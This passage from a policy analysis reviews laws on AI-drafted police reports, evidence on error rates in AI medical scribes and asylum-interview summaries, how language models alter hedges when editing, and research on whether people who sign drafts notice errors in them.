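Utah acted first but required less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (SB 180), in force since 7 May 2025, requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI and their AI-assisted records to include a disclaimer and a certification.

| | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Set sentence, plus the name of each AI program | A disclaimer that the record contains AI content |
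| What the officer signs | Reviewed the report; facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
| First draft | Agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | User and any footage used | No requirement |
| Coverage | Reports drafted from recordings or dictation | Any police record made partly with generative AI |

Utah's law is broader and would cover the officer who used the chatbot. But it mostly reflects the view that whoever signs a report is responsible for its text. Readers learn that AI was involved but get nothing to check the report against.

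EFF predicted in late 2025 that many more states would follow in 2026, but at least two attempts failed. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, would have made agencies publish which of their software's safeguards they required, ignored or let officers switch off. These safeguards included minimum editing requirements and deliberate errors that an officer has to find and remove. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). In Virginia, a House committee voted 21–1 in February to table a bill requiring police policies on AI, according to the political tracker VPAP (2026).

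There is little public evidence on whether Californian agencies comply with SB 524. The best sign that the law has had an effect is the new setting for keeping drafts in Axon's Draft One. When Newsom signed the bill, EFF warned that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed it within months. But an administrator has to turn the setting on and can set it up incorrectly. If she links the deletion of drafts to the deletion of footage, and her agency keeps reports longer than footage, the drafts will be deleted too early, as Axon warns in its manual. An auditor could check compliance quite easily by asking for the first drafts of fifty reports that carry the AI notice.

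### What the police objected to

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) quotes a submission against the bill from the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers. The association feared that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable, even if an officer had used AI only to fix his grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit the notice however carefully he had checked the text. It also argued that clerical slips in keeping drafts could lead to accusations of misconduct, and that agencies would have to pay for storage, training and officers' time.

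The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, answered that Draft One could already meet all the bill's requirements with a change of settings. EFF, which also supported the bill, said at about the same time that Draft One couldn't comply because it didn't keep first drafts. EFF was right, so the police had more reason to worry about the practicalities than the sponsor acknowledged.

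Storage is a poor objection to keeping drafts, however. The longest draft that Draft One offers is about 800 words, or a few kilobytes, and police already store the much larger video. A doctor who records five hours of appointments a day would produce only roughly 150 megabytes of compressed speech. The main burden is people's time, because someone has to find the right file, listen to it, remove details about third parties and decide whether the other side is entitled to it.

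That burden could be heavy for a prosecutor's office with thousands of cases. A defence lawyer might demand the first draft in all of them and find nothing of interest in most. She might also use a silly error that the officer had corrected, such as the draft in which he turned into a frog, to make the jury distrust the whole report. I

 think the answer a supporter should give is that this is what disclosure has always cost. A draft that an officer has thoroughly corrected is also good evidence that he read it, so careful officers have something to gain from keeping it. The officers with most to fear are those whose signed reports match the first draft word for word.

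### The privacy case for deletion

Privacy is a more serious objection. Body cameras film people in their homes on some of the worst days of their lives, including children and neighbours who are not suspects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that companies or agencies might one day combine these recordings with facial recognition, which California's police have been free to use since a state ban expired in 2023. The committee found no evidence that report-writing tools were being used for this, but added the limits on vendors as a precaution.

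Police departments record and store this footage whether or not they use AI, so keeping a first draft adds little to the risk. But most doctors never recorded appointments before they had AI scribes, so requiring them to keep the audio would create a huge new collection of intimate conversations. Hackers could steal it, and a divorcing spouse or an employer might try to obtain it through a lawsuit. A patient who knows that her voice will stay on a server for years may decide not to ask whether cannabis is causing her symptoms, and even an accurate note of the appointment would then leave out her cannabis use.

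Patients have sued over the recordings. Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego recorded appointments for an AI scribe without patients' written consent. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes a complaint that also alleges clinicians' devices sent the conversations to external servers. These claims are about making and sharing the recordings, which deleting them afterwards would not undo. But prompt deletion limits how much anyone can steal or misuse later, so a clinic facing such claims has reason to prefer it.

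### Recordings as dictation

The medical associations in *Raphael v. Mantei* gave a different reason for treating recordings as disposable. They told the Washington court that an AI scribe's audio and transcripts were "merely temporary administrative tools", like dictation or handwritten notes. Doctors have long dictated notes for someone else to type, and nobody regarded the tape as part of the patient's record. According to Henry, the associations wanted all such aids protected from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's evidence.

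The comparison with dictation tapes is only partly right. A tape contains the doctor's own account, composed after she has decided what matters, so the typed note preserves most of it. A recording of the appointment also contains the patient's words, and the software makes the first selection from them. Deleting the recording removes the only independent evidence of what the patient said. The associations could fairly answer that patients lose nothing they had before, but the notes now contain a kind of mistake they didn't before, and the recording is the best way to find it.

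The Clark County Superior Court judge accepted the comparison on narrow statutory grounds. Washington's Uniform Healthcare Information Act entitles patients to see or copy their recorded healthcare information within 15 working days of a written request. The Act exempts information compiled and used "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The judge defined an administrative purpose as one "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that helping doctors write up appointments qualified.

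Another court might give more weight to the word "solely". Helping to write the medical record is an internal task, but it also contributes directly to the patient's care, because other doctors will rely on that record. The judge was deciding only what a patient can obtain by asking for her records. The ruling leaves open what she could obtain through discovery in a malpractice case, and whether a clinic may delete a recording once she has asked for it.

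Gail Raphael's request is also an imperfect example for supporters of keeping recordings. Before withdrawing from her care, her doctor had discussed failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and Henry mentions no complaint that the AI had misreported anything. Clinics can reasonably expect many such requests from patients who are unhappy with the doctor rather than the note.

At a California legislative hearing in May 2025, a doctor described an HIV-positive patient whose AI-written note listed them as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. Anyone with the recording could correct this in a minute. Without it, the patient would have to persuade a doctor to change a signed note, and might sound defensive in trying.

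Clinics could answer much of the privacy objection by telling the patient when the note is ready, keeping the recording for a few months, and then deleting it unless she disputes something. That would protect patients who read their notes promptly. But the patient with the pine needles might not discover the mistake until a new doctor asked about drug use, long after the clinic had deleted the recording.

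## How often AI summaries change what was said

How long a clinic should keep its recordings depends partly on how often an AI scribe makes errors such as recording a mention of pine needles as drug use. In two of the more careful studies published in 2026, about a third of AI-drafted clinical notes contained at least one error. In one of these studies, doctors judged that about one draft in twenty could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. Published error rates range from about 1.5% of sentences to 97% of notes, mostly because researchers count different things and apply different standards. The kinds of errors are more consistent across studies, and many result from how the software works.

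### Why summaries go wrong

A 15-minute consultation may run to 2,000 words and the note to a few hundred, so the model has to leave out most of the conversation. It usually has no access to the patient's chart, which would help show what is new or important. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated family-practice visits to six products. All six left out essential information, most often about the history of the illness or the patient's social circumstances and habits. Some also lost detail within a phrase, changing "Colles fracture", a particular break near the wrist, to "fracture" or "dog fracture".

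Templates cause a different problem. Clinical notes usually follow fixed headings, and doctors record their examination findings under "Objective". A language model writes whatever text is likely to come next, and in most notes findings come after that heading, so the model is unlikely to leave the section empty even when it should. Three of the six products that Ha's team tested put material under "Objective" although no examination had taken place.

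In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in telephone consultations, which two of three commercial scribes wrote up as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The invented "refused transport" in the Carnegie Mellon assault report may have a similar origin, since police reports also have stock phrases.

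Software also confuses speakers, especially when a third person joins the conversation. Two of the six products in Ha's study often failed to tell three voices apart, and their notes attributed the third person's statements to the patient. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, mention a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Software can also miss corrections people make as they talk. In one consultation Fox's team found, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two products recorded it as given.

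Hedges, such as "I think" and "maybe", are easy to lose because a summary can drop them and still cover every topic. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube. Condensing tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers set up the input. This is a problem for witness statements because witnesses say "maybe" far more often than "it is possible that".

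Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes and found that doctors sometimes added hedges, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to". These changes made up only about 4% of the 713 edits analysed. The researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether the software had dropped a hedge or the doctor had become more cautious after seeing her opinion in writing.

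Finally, a product that works only from sound misses whatever nobody says aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten pharmacists record 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines through camera glasses. They ran each recording through the same AI model with and without the video. The model got the strength and form of the medicine right 97% of the time with video but only 28% with sound alone, because the details were on a label that nobody had read out. Omissions rose from 10 with video to 358 without it. The team had tuned the model's instructions for video, and the medicine packets were always present, so the gap is probably smaller in an ordinary clinic.

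A pause can signal hesitation or discomfort but does not appear in the transcript, according to a University of Edinburgh review covered in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). A witness who waits ten seconds before agreeing that the man had a knife can therefore produce the same transcript as one who agrees at once. Silence is harder to put into words than an examination, which doctors can describe aloud as they do it, though Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, calls this "a little weird" for beginners in the same article.

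### Ontario's test of 20 products

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the province chose the AI scribes on its approved list. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The bidders ran the recordings through their software and returned the notes, which medical professionals assessed.

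All 20 products that the province later approved had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated information, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. One fabricated statement, "no masses found", could keep the next doctor from looking for masses.

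These products won approval because accuracy counted for only 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved products averaged 12 points out of 20 for accuracy, but a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed.

Two recordings are too few to show how often any of these products makes mistakes in ordinary use. The audit doesn't name the drug or drugs that the twelve products got wrong. If it was one name that speech-recognition software often mistranscribes, that name alone could explain most of the failures. The recordings also evidently involved mental health, where a summary can lose more nuance than it would for a visit about a sprained ankle.

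The results probably look better than they should because nobody watched the bidders produce the notes. Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations, so a bidder could have run each recording several times and sent in the best note, or corrected a note by hand. Bidders did sign a statement that the notes were unedited. The auditor found that the process would have made cheating easy, but found no evidence that anyone cheated.

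The software has also changed since the tests. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which reports on a June meeting where the Auditor General presented the findings, cautions that they apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. It puts the share of products with omissions at 30%, which matches the six that missed mental health details in both tests. The share rises to 85% if it includes every product that missed them at least once.

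### Error rates per note

Testers can give every product the same task in simulated visits, but real patients digress and may bring relatives. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 real visits and rated 356 of the drafts. Taylor and colleagues report omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained statements made during the visit that the software included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person.

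The doctors also scored each error for the harm it could do if it stayed in the note. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, at least one error scored four or five out of five. These errors included wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes, adding an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with errors this serious in two months. The doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated.

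The doctors were checking drafts against their own memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and couldn't report the omission of anything they had forgotten themselves, which would make the omission rate too low. But the survey defined an omission as anything the doctor would have included if she had written the note without AI, so some of the 18% may reflect personal preference. The doctors had volunteered to try the software, and most rated fewer drafts than the 20 requested.

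Fox and colleagues tested newer software by checking its notes against transcripts. They ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors, and the team wrote others. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and two other AI reviewers were told to reject any they reasonably could. After this review, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error that the reviewers had not rejected. Many of these errors concerned allergies, medicines or invented details of the patient's identity.

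An AI reviewer can make mistakes, so two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33. Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital that connects its AI scribe to patients' records, because the software could take names and dates from the records instead of inventing them. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

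The error rate also varied with the conversation. The team had planted traps in some of its own scenarios, expecting scribes to mishandle them, but only 18% of those notes contained a surviving error, compared with 43% of notes from the recorded British consultations. Natural conversation may be harder to summarise than a script, even one containing traps. If so, tests on scripted visits, which are common in this field, could make the products look better than they are.

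### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and caseworkers use the summaries to get to know a case or return to it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which the summaries cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or about a third.

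Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation does not separate omissions from fabrications or give the threshold for withdrawing a summary. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group, adds that no outsider knows how the errors were spread across nationalities, languages and types of case. The rate could be much higher than 9% for people who spoke through an interpreter.

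In a survey answered by 26 caseworkers, 23%, or only about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found no sign that the tool made them better or worse. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty one.

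The minister Norris (2026) said in *Asylum*, a written answer to a question in Parliament, that the tool went into operational use on 27 April 2026. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, he replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not say whether specialists would still read every summary, as they did in the pilot when they found the 9% that were faulty.

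The applicant can't catch these mistakes either. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports a legal opinion that the tool may "filter out" crucial information and that the department does not share the tool's output with the asylum seeker. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers came "around March, I think", and the summary says "in March". If her documents point to April, a caseworker working from the summary might see a contradiction when she was only unsure.

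### When the instruction is only to edit

Software can't turn a long interview into a page without losing something, but people who ask a chatbot only to tidy their grammar, as the witnesses in *Godwin* said they had, expect to lose nothing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave three models the essays and an expert's feedback, asked for various kinds of revision, including minimal edits and grammar corrections, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

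One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for such cars. A grammar edit by Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the quoted words to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason and dropped the "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

The overall measurements are harder to interpret than that one example. Abdulhai's team measured changes in meaning partly by converting each essay into coordinates that place similar texts close together, but these coordinates also depend on style. Some changes of substance may also have been responses to the expert feedback. The word counts are more concrete. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Losing an "I" can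 matter in a witness statement, because changing "I saw the car swerve" to "the car swerved" removes the information about who was watching.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed how certain the sentence sounded in 38–64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24–38% of the radiology ones. On the radiology sentences, four of the five models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. In one case, the radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

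Those rates would overstate how often certainty changes in ordinary reports, because the researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained hedges. When the models rewrote the findings sections of whole reports, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences, though the researchers have not tested that measurement as thoroughly. Another language model judged certainty in both cases. For single sentences, it agreed with the consensus of 129 people somewhat better than the average person did, but the people often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain.

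Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing radiology sentences. Clearer instructions helped only partly. On the scientific paraphrases, telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of changed sentences from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors no longer tended towards overconfidence. That would improve the average across many statements, but a summary could still remove the "maybe" from an individual witness's statement.

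Errors can also build up when a model rewrites its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. They told each model to make a reversible edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then to undo it. A perfect model would return the original document. The three best models had lost or corrupted 3–6% of the content after two such steps and an average of 25% after 20.

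Hardly anyone puts a witness statement through 20 complicated edits, so the 25% figure doesn't show what happens in a solicitor's office. But errors can still build up in records that pass through several versions. A clinic might draft a note, shorten it, reformat it for an insurer and simplify it for the patient. If the software works from the previous version each time instead of the transcript, it will carry forward every earlier mistake and may add more.

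Results varied widely by model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had one of the worst results in Laban's test, retaining only 15% of the content. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies it as the model behind the Home Office's summaries. Summarising an interview is a different task from repeatedly editing a ledger, but the result is a reason to test the Home Office's tool again with a newer model.

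### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Measurement | Unit | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | Product, tested twice | Medical professionals | 45% fabricated something; 85% missed mental health details |
| Taylor and colleagues | Note | The treating doctor, from memory | 11.5% had fabrications; 18% had omissions |
| Fox and colleagues | Note | AI models, with the transcript | 31.3% had an error of some kind; 15.4% had omissions |
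| Menz and colleagues, sound only | Single detail, such as a dose | Two evaluators, against a pharmacist's version | 17% missing; 2% wrong |
| Home Office | Interview summary | Technical specialists | 9% inaccurate or incomplete |

A whole note is more likely to contain an error than a single sentence is. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. The 11.5% at Davis is a share of notes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. For a 40-sentence note it is about 45%. The true figures would be lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad notes, but a rate of 1.47% per sentence is compatible with a much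 higher rate per note.

Rates per product rise in the same way with the number of tests. A product that fabricates something in 11.5% of its notes has about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in two tests and a 91% chance in 20. With enough recordings, Ontario would have found fabrications in nearly every product. Eleven products missed mental health details in one of Ontario's two tests and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had such an omission. Even per note, this is three times the Davis rate, perhaps because Ontario's evaluators all had the same few important details to look for.

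The standard for what counts as an error matters even more. Fox's team gave the same AI reviewer the same possible errors twice, first with strict instructions and then with lenient ones. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79% under the lenient ones. The share of notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Much of the disagreement probably concerns reasonable inferences, such as the "mph" that the software added to the road-accident witness's "forty". If one reviewer accepts it as obvious and another marks it as an addition, they will report different error rates for the same text.

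Studies also divide by different totals, such as all errors or all notes. Omissions made up 54–86% of all errors in several earlier audits but only 23% in Fox's. Still, 15.4% of the notes in Fox's study contained an omission, close to the 18% at Davis, so the smaller share of errors doesn't show that newer products have largely stopped leaving things out. The two rates may be close partly by chance, since one study relied on doctors' memories and the other on AI reviewers. The safest comparisons are between products that the same reviewers have tested on the same recordings, and a hospital choosing a scribe could run such a test itself.

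## Whether people notice errors in text they confirm

People usually answer worries about faulty first drafts by saying that a person checks each one before signing it, a reassurance Fox and colleagues mention at the start of their audit. This would be a good answer if signers caught most errors, but it is hard to find out whether they do. When a doctor leaves a sentence unchanged, she may have missed a mistake or judged the sentence correct, and nobody can tell which without a recording. Elections allow a clearer test because researchers can log which candidate a voter picked on a screen and compare that with what the machine printed.

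### Voters with one wrong race on the ballot

Many American voters mark their choices on a touchscreen, which then prints a paper ballot for them to check and feed into a scanner. The paper is the official record. If a hacked machine prints the wrong name, an audit of the paper ballots will not reveal the error, so only the voter can catch it.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues built a voting machine that altered people's votes when it printed their ballots. In July and September 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 volunteers that the study was about the usability of a new type of voting machine. People voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 midterm ballot. The screen summarised their choices correctly, but the software changed one race on every printed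 ballot. In most versions of the experiment, it could switch the candidate, remove the vote or add one where the voter had made no choice. An observer noted whether each person seemed to examine the paper for at least two seconds.

Ninety-one people voted without special prompting. Of these, 40% looked at the printed ballot, 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong, and 7.8% identified the change in an exit survey. The team tried several ways to get other volunteers to check the printed ballot.

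| What the voter got | People | Examined the ballot | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record of your vote" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: a question about whether they had carefully reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
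| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" prompt | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it never noticed it. Speaking to voters after their ballots had printed raised the share who reported the error to about 14%. But people can look at a ballot without checking it. When a poll worker told 25 voters that the paper was the official record, 23 examined it but only four reported the error.

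Reporting rose sharply only among people who carried a list. Bernhard's team asked 34 volunteers to vote for a given list of candidates, and 26 did so exactly. Of those 26, 73% reported the error, while only one of the eight who didn't follow the list exactly noticed it. With a list, a voter can compare two pieces of paper line by line instead of remembering 13 choices.

The 73% figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers generated the list at random, with a mixture of parties, so people may have looked harder because the names were unfamiliar and they wanted to be sure they had followed instructions. People who follow a list exactly may also be careful in general. The groups were also small, so one or two people could change the percentages considerably.

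Voters who noticed the error also took longer, spending an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for everyone else.

Of the 44 voters who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought it might have been their own mistake. One did not remember voting for a member of Congress but supposed they might have. A witness who finds an unfamiliar detail in a tidy AI draft could easily reason the same way, especially if she is nervous and a police officer is waiting.

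Other voters noticed the error because it broke a pattern. Of the 105 people who had voted for a single party throughout, 15 caught the change, and six of those said that a candidate from another party had stood out. An AI draft contains fewer such clues, because an invented "refused transport" looks like any other line in a police report.

People have little reason to care about a mock election with a nine-month-old ballot, and a real witness or patient has more at stake. But obscure races can't fully explain the low figures. Among the unprompted voters, 37 had a change in one of the top five contests, such as governor or US senator, and only five of them identified it in the survey.

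The study also suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how many errors software makes. All 91 unprompted voters received a false ballot, but only six told a poll worker. A police department or clinic whose signers report six errors may have many more in its files.

### Earlier tests of review screens

Before paper printouts became common, researchers tested whether voters notice changes on the confirmation screen, which summarises their choices and asks them to check those choices before they become final. People signing AI drafts see something similar. *Voter Review and Verification of Ballots*, by Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues, brings together four such studies that used the same basic method.

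In the first, a 2007 doctoral dissertation by Everett, 32% of 53 people in Houston noticed that the review screen was wrong. Among participants whom Everett had told how to vote, 52% noticed, compared with 12% of those who had made their own choices. As in Ann Arbor, the people with instructions had something to compare the screen with.

Campbell and Byrne improved the review screen in 2009. They strengthened the instruction to review, added each candidate's party and highlighted any race without a vote. Half of their 108 participants noticed the changes. They were much better at spotting a vote that the software had removed (69%) than one it had switched to another candidate (39%), presumably because the screen drew attention to the empty race. In 2013, Gilbert and colleagues showed only four races at a time and then gave people a paper ballot as a second chance to check. On screen, 74%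 noticed, and the paper ballot raised the total to 90%. In a study by Acemyan and colleagues the same year, only 25% of 125 students noticed. The students were taking part for course credit.

How well people check varied widely in these tests, with results between 25% and 90%. Much depends on how much the design slows them down and whether they have anything to check against. All of these tests were easier than reviewing a police report. Each line of a ballot contains one name, which is either right or wrong, while a sentence in a report can be mostly true and still have the wrong verb, speaker or level of confidence.

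People can also think accurate text is wrong. At a 2018 primary in Tennessee, DeMillo and Marks showed voters a blank ballot and asked whether it matched the one they had just used. Eight of the 59 people who saw the real ballot said it was wrong, while 22 of the 39 who saw an altered one said it was correct. A signer who relies on memory may likewise change a few things that the software got right.

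### Terms that almost nobody opens

Most people never open the text they agree to online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed the clause.

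These figures don't apply to witnesses or doctors. Skipping a licence agreement is often sensible, since a shopper can't negotiate the terms and will probably never need them. A witness statement is usually much shorter and describes something the witness saw, and she may be questioned on it in court.

The figures are relevant, however, to people who sign a document after reading only an AI's summary of it. They suggest that without a summary, people would often read nothing at all, which is a point in the summary's favour. They also suggest that hardly anyone will open the full document to check the summary.

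### Witnesses and their altered answers

Defenders of the own-words view worry that a tidy draft can change what a witness remembers. In *(Choice) Blind Justice*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018) review research on this, including two experiments they published in 2016.

Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* describes the first experiment. Researchers showed 186 people a slideshow in which someone steals a woman's wallet. Fifteen minutes later, they asked the kind of questions a police officer would ask, such as the colour of the thief's jacket. After another 15 minutes, they showed participants their own answers, three of which had been changed, and asked follow-up questions about them. Most people did not notice the changes. After a final 15-minute break, everyone answered the original questions again.

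According to the Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer*, people answered on scales with 15 options, such as a set of colour swatches, and the researchers then moved some of the answers four places along the scale. In the final test, participants' answers had shifted towards the false ones.

In the second experiment, 379 people viewed a line-up of six faces to identify a thief who had stolen from a car. After each participant had chosen a face, the researchers showed some of them a different one, told them it was the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Over half did not notice the switch. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of the people who had missed the switch changed their identification, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Most of those who changed picked the face that the researchers had falsely told them was their original choice.

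The gap between 54% and 13% probably overstates the effect of the switch, because people with hazy memories are more likely both to miss it and to change their minds anyway. A fairer test compares everyone who saw a switched face with people whose choice the researchers left alone. Those who saw a switched face still changed their choice significantly more often, with 35% picking someone new.

If AI drafts have the same effect, cross-examination is less likely to expose an error that a witness missed, because her memory will have changed to match her statement.

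Cochran and colleagues think that reviewing her own police answers may have changed Sheryl Hilde's memory of who attacked her. An attacker shot Hilde and killed her husband at a campsite in Oregon in 2003. On the way to hospital, she told a first responder that the attacker was Samuel Lawson, a man she had seen earlier at the site. But she also identified the helicopter pilot as the attacker, and said that she had never seen the attackers' faces. Two days later, medicated and unable to speak because of a breathing tube, she failed to pick Lawson from a set of photographs. The police then asked her leading questions until she indicated that it was him. Weeks afterwards, she had no memory of that interview. When officers asked her to review her answers from it, she came to believe them, and she testified at Lawson's trial that she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted Lawson, but prosecutors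 dropped the charges in 2014, after an appeal. Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that no single case can prove what changed a person's memory, but the police record contained answers that the officers had largely supplied.

Medical notes could have a similar effect on patients. In a study that Cochran and colleagues describe, people rated their own psychological symptoms, such as excessive worrying, and researchers secretly raised some of the ratings before asking about them. More than 60% did not notice, and a week later they rated those symptoms higher than the ones whose ratings had not been changed. A patient who reads in an AI-drafted note that her anxiety is severe might describe it that way at the next appointment.

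People are more alert when an error could get them into trouble. In another experiment, researchers altered participants' answers to a questionnaire about misbehaviour, for example by changing how often they had shoplifted from "never" to "sometimes". Participants missed only about 15% of these changes on the same day, but 36% after a week. A suspect may therefore check an AI draft of his interview more effectively than a bystander would, at least if he sees it promptly.

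### Witnesses and statements they wrote themselves

People should find their own text the easiest to check. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed 101 people, nearly all students, a short film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop. Each person typed a statement about it. The researchers then secretly changed up to four details, such as a bystander's hair colour, gave each person a printout of the altered statement to read and interviewed them about it.

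Participants challenged 74% of the changes during the reading or the interview when less than half an hour had passed, 75% after two days, and only 37% after a month. After a month, about half of the participants still objected to a false claim that the attacker had pushed the woman to the ground, but only 10% noticed that the bystanders now walked their bicycles away instead of riding them.

These results partly support the own-words view. People who have composed a statement seem to know it fairly well, and they did better here than in studies where somebody else wrote down their answers. Sagana and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by van Bergen and others, in which participants caught 55% of the changes to a transcribed statement after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. The comparison is rough, however, because the experiments used different films and different errors.

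The interviews also made errors easier to catch than they usually are when someone signs a statement. The interviewer asked about every altered detail, which gave the participant a second chance to object. A witness who only has to read and sign a statement would probably catch fewer errors.

AI has an advantage in timing because software can draft a statement within minutes, while the witness still remembers what she said. A typed statement that arrives by post three weeks later may reach her after she has forgotten. The advantage disappears if she signs the AI draft quickly at the station and only reads it properly before the trial.

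How she reviews the draft may matter even more. Sagana and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson, who made six changes while transcribing each participant's account and then told them to look for mistakes. Participants who read the statement aloud themselves found 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. This is only one experiment, but the result is worrying because reading a text to the signer is the traditional protection for someone who can't read it. Australian federal law relies on the same procedure when the police can't record a suspect's interview, and a solicitor used it to take Mrs Gill through her will.

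Institutions should take a witness seriously when she does object. Across Sagana's three experiments, participants correctly identified 210 changes, including some they mentioned only in a later questionnaire, and suspected 23 details that nobody had changed. So about nine in ten of their objections were right. The proportion would be lower for a draft with few errors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a witness who says "I never said that" is having second thoughts.

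None of these studies used AI, and all of them tested changes to concrete facts, so they don't show whether a witness would notice that a draft had dropped her "maybe". Some evidence from real police work suggests she might not. Milne's team checked 15 British statements, all signed by the witness or victim, and found that some of the errors made the witness sound surer than she had been.

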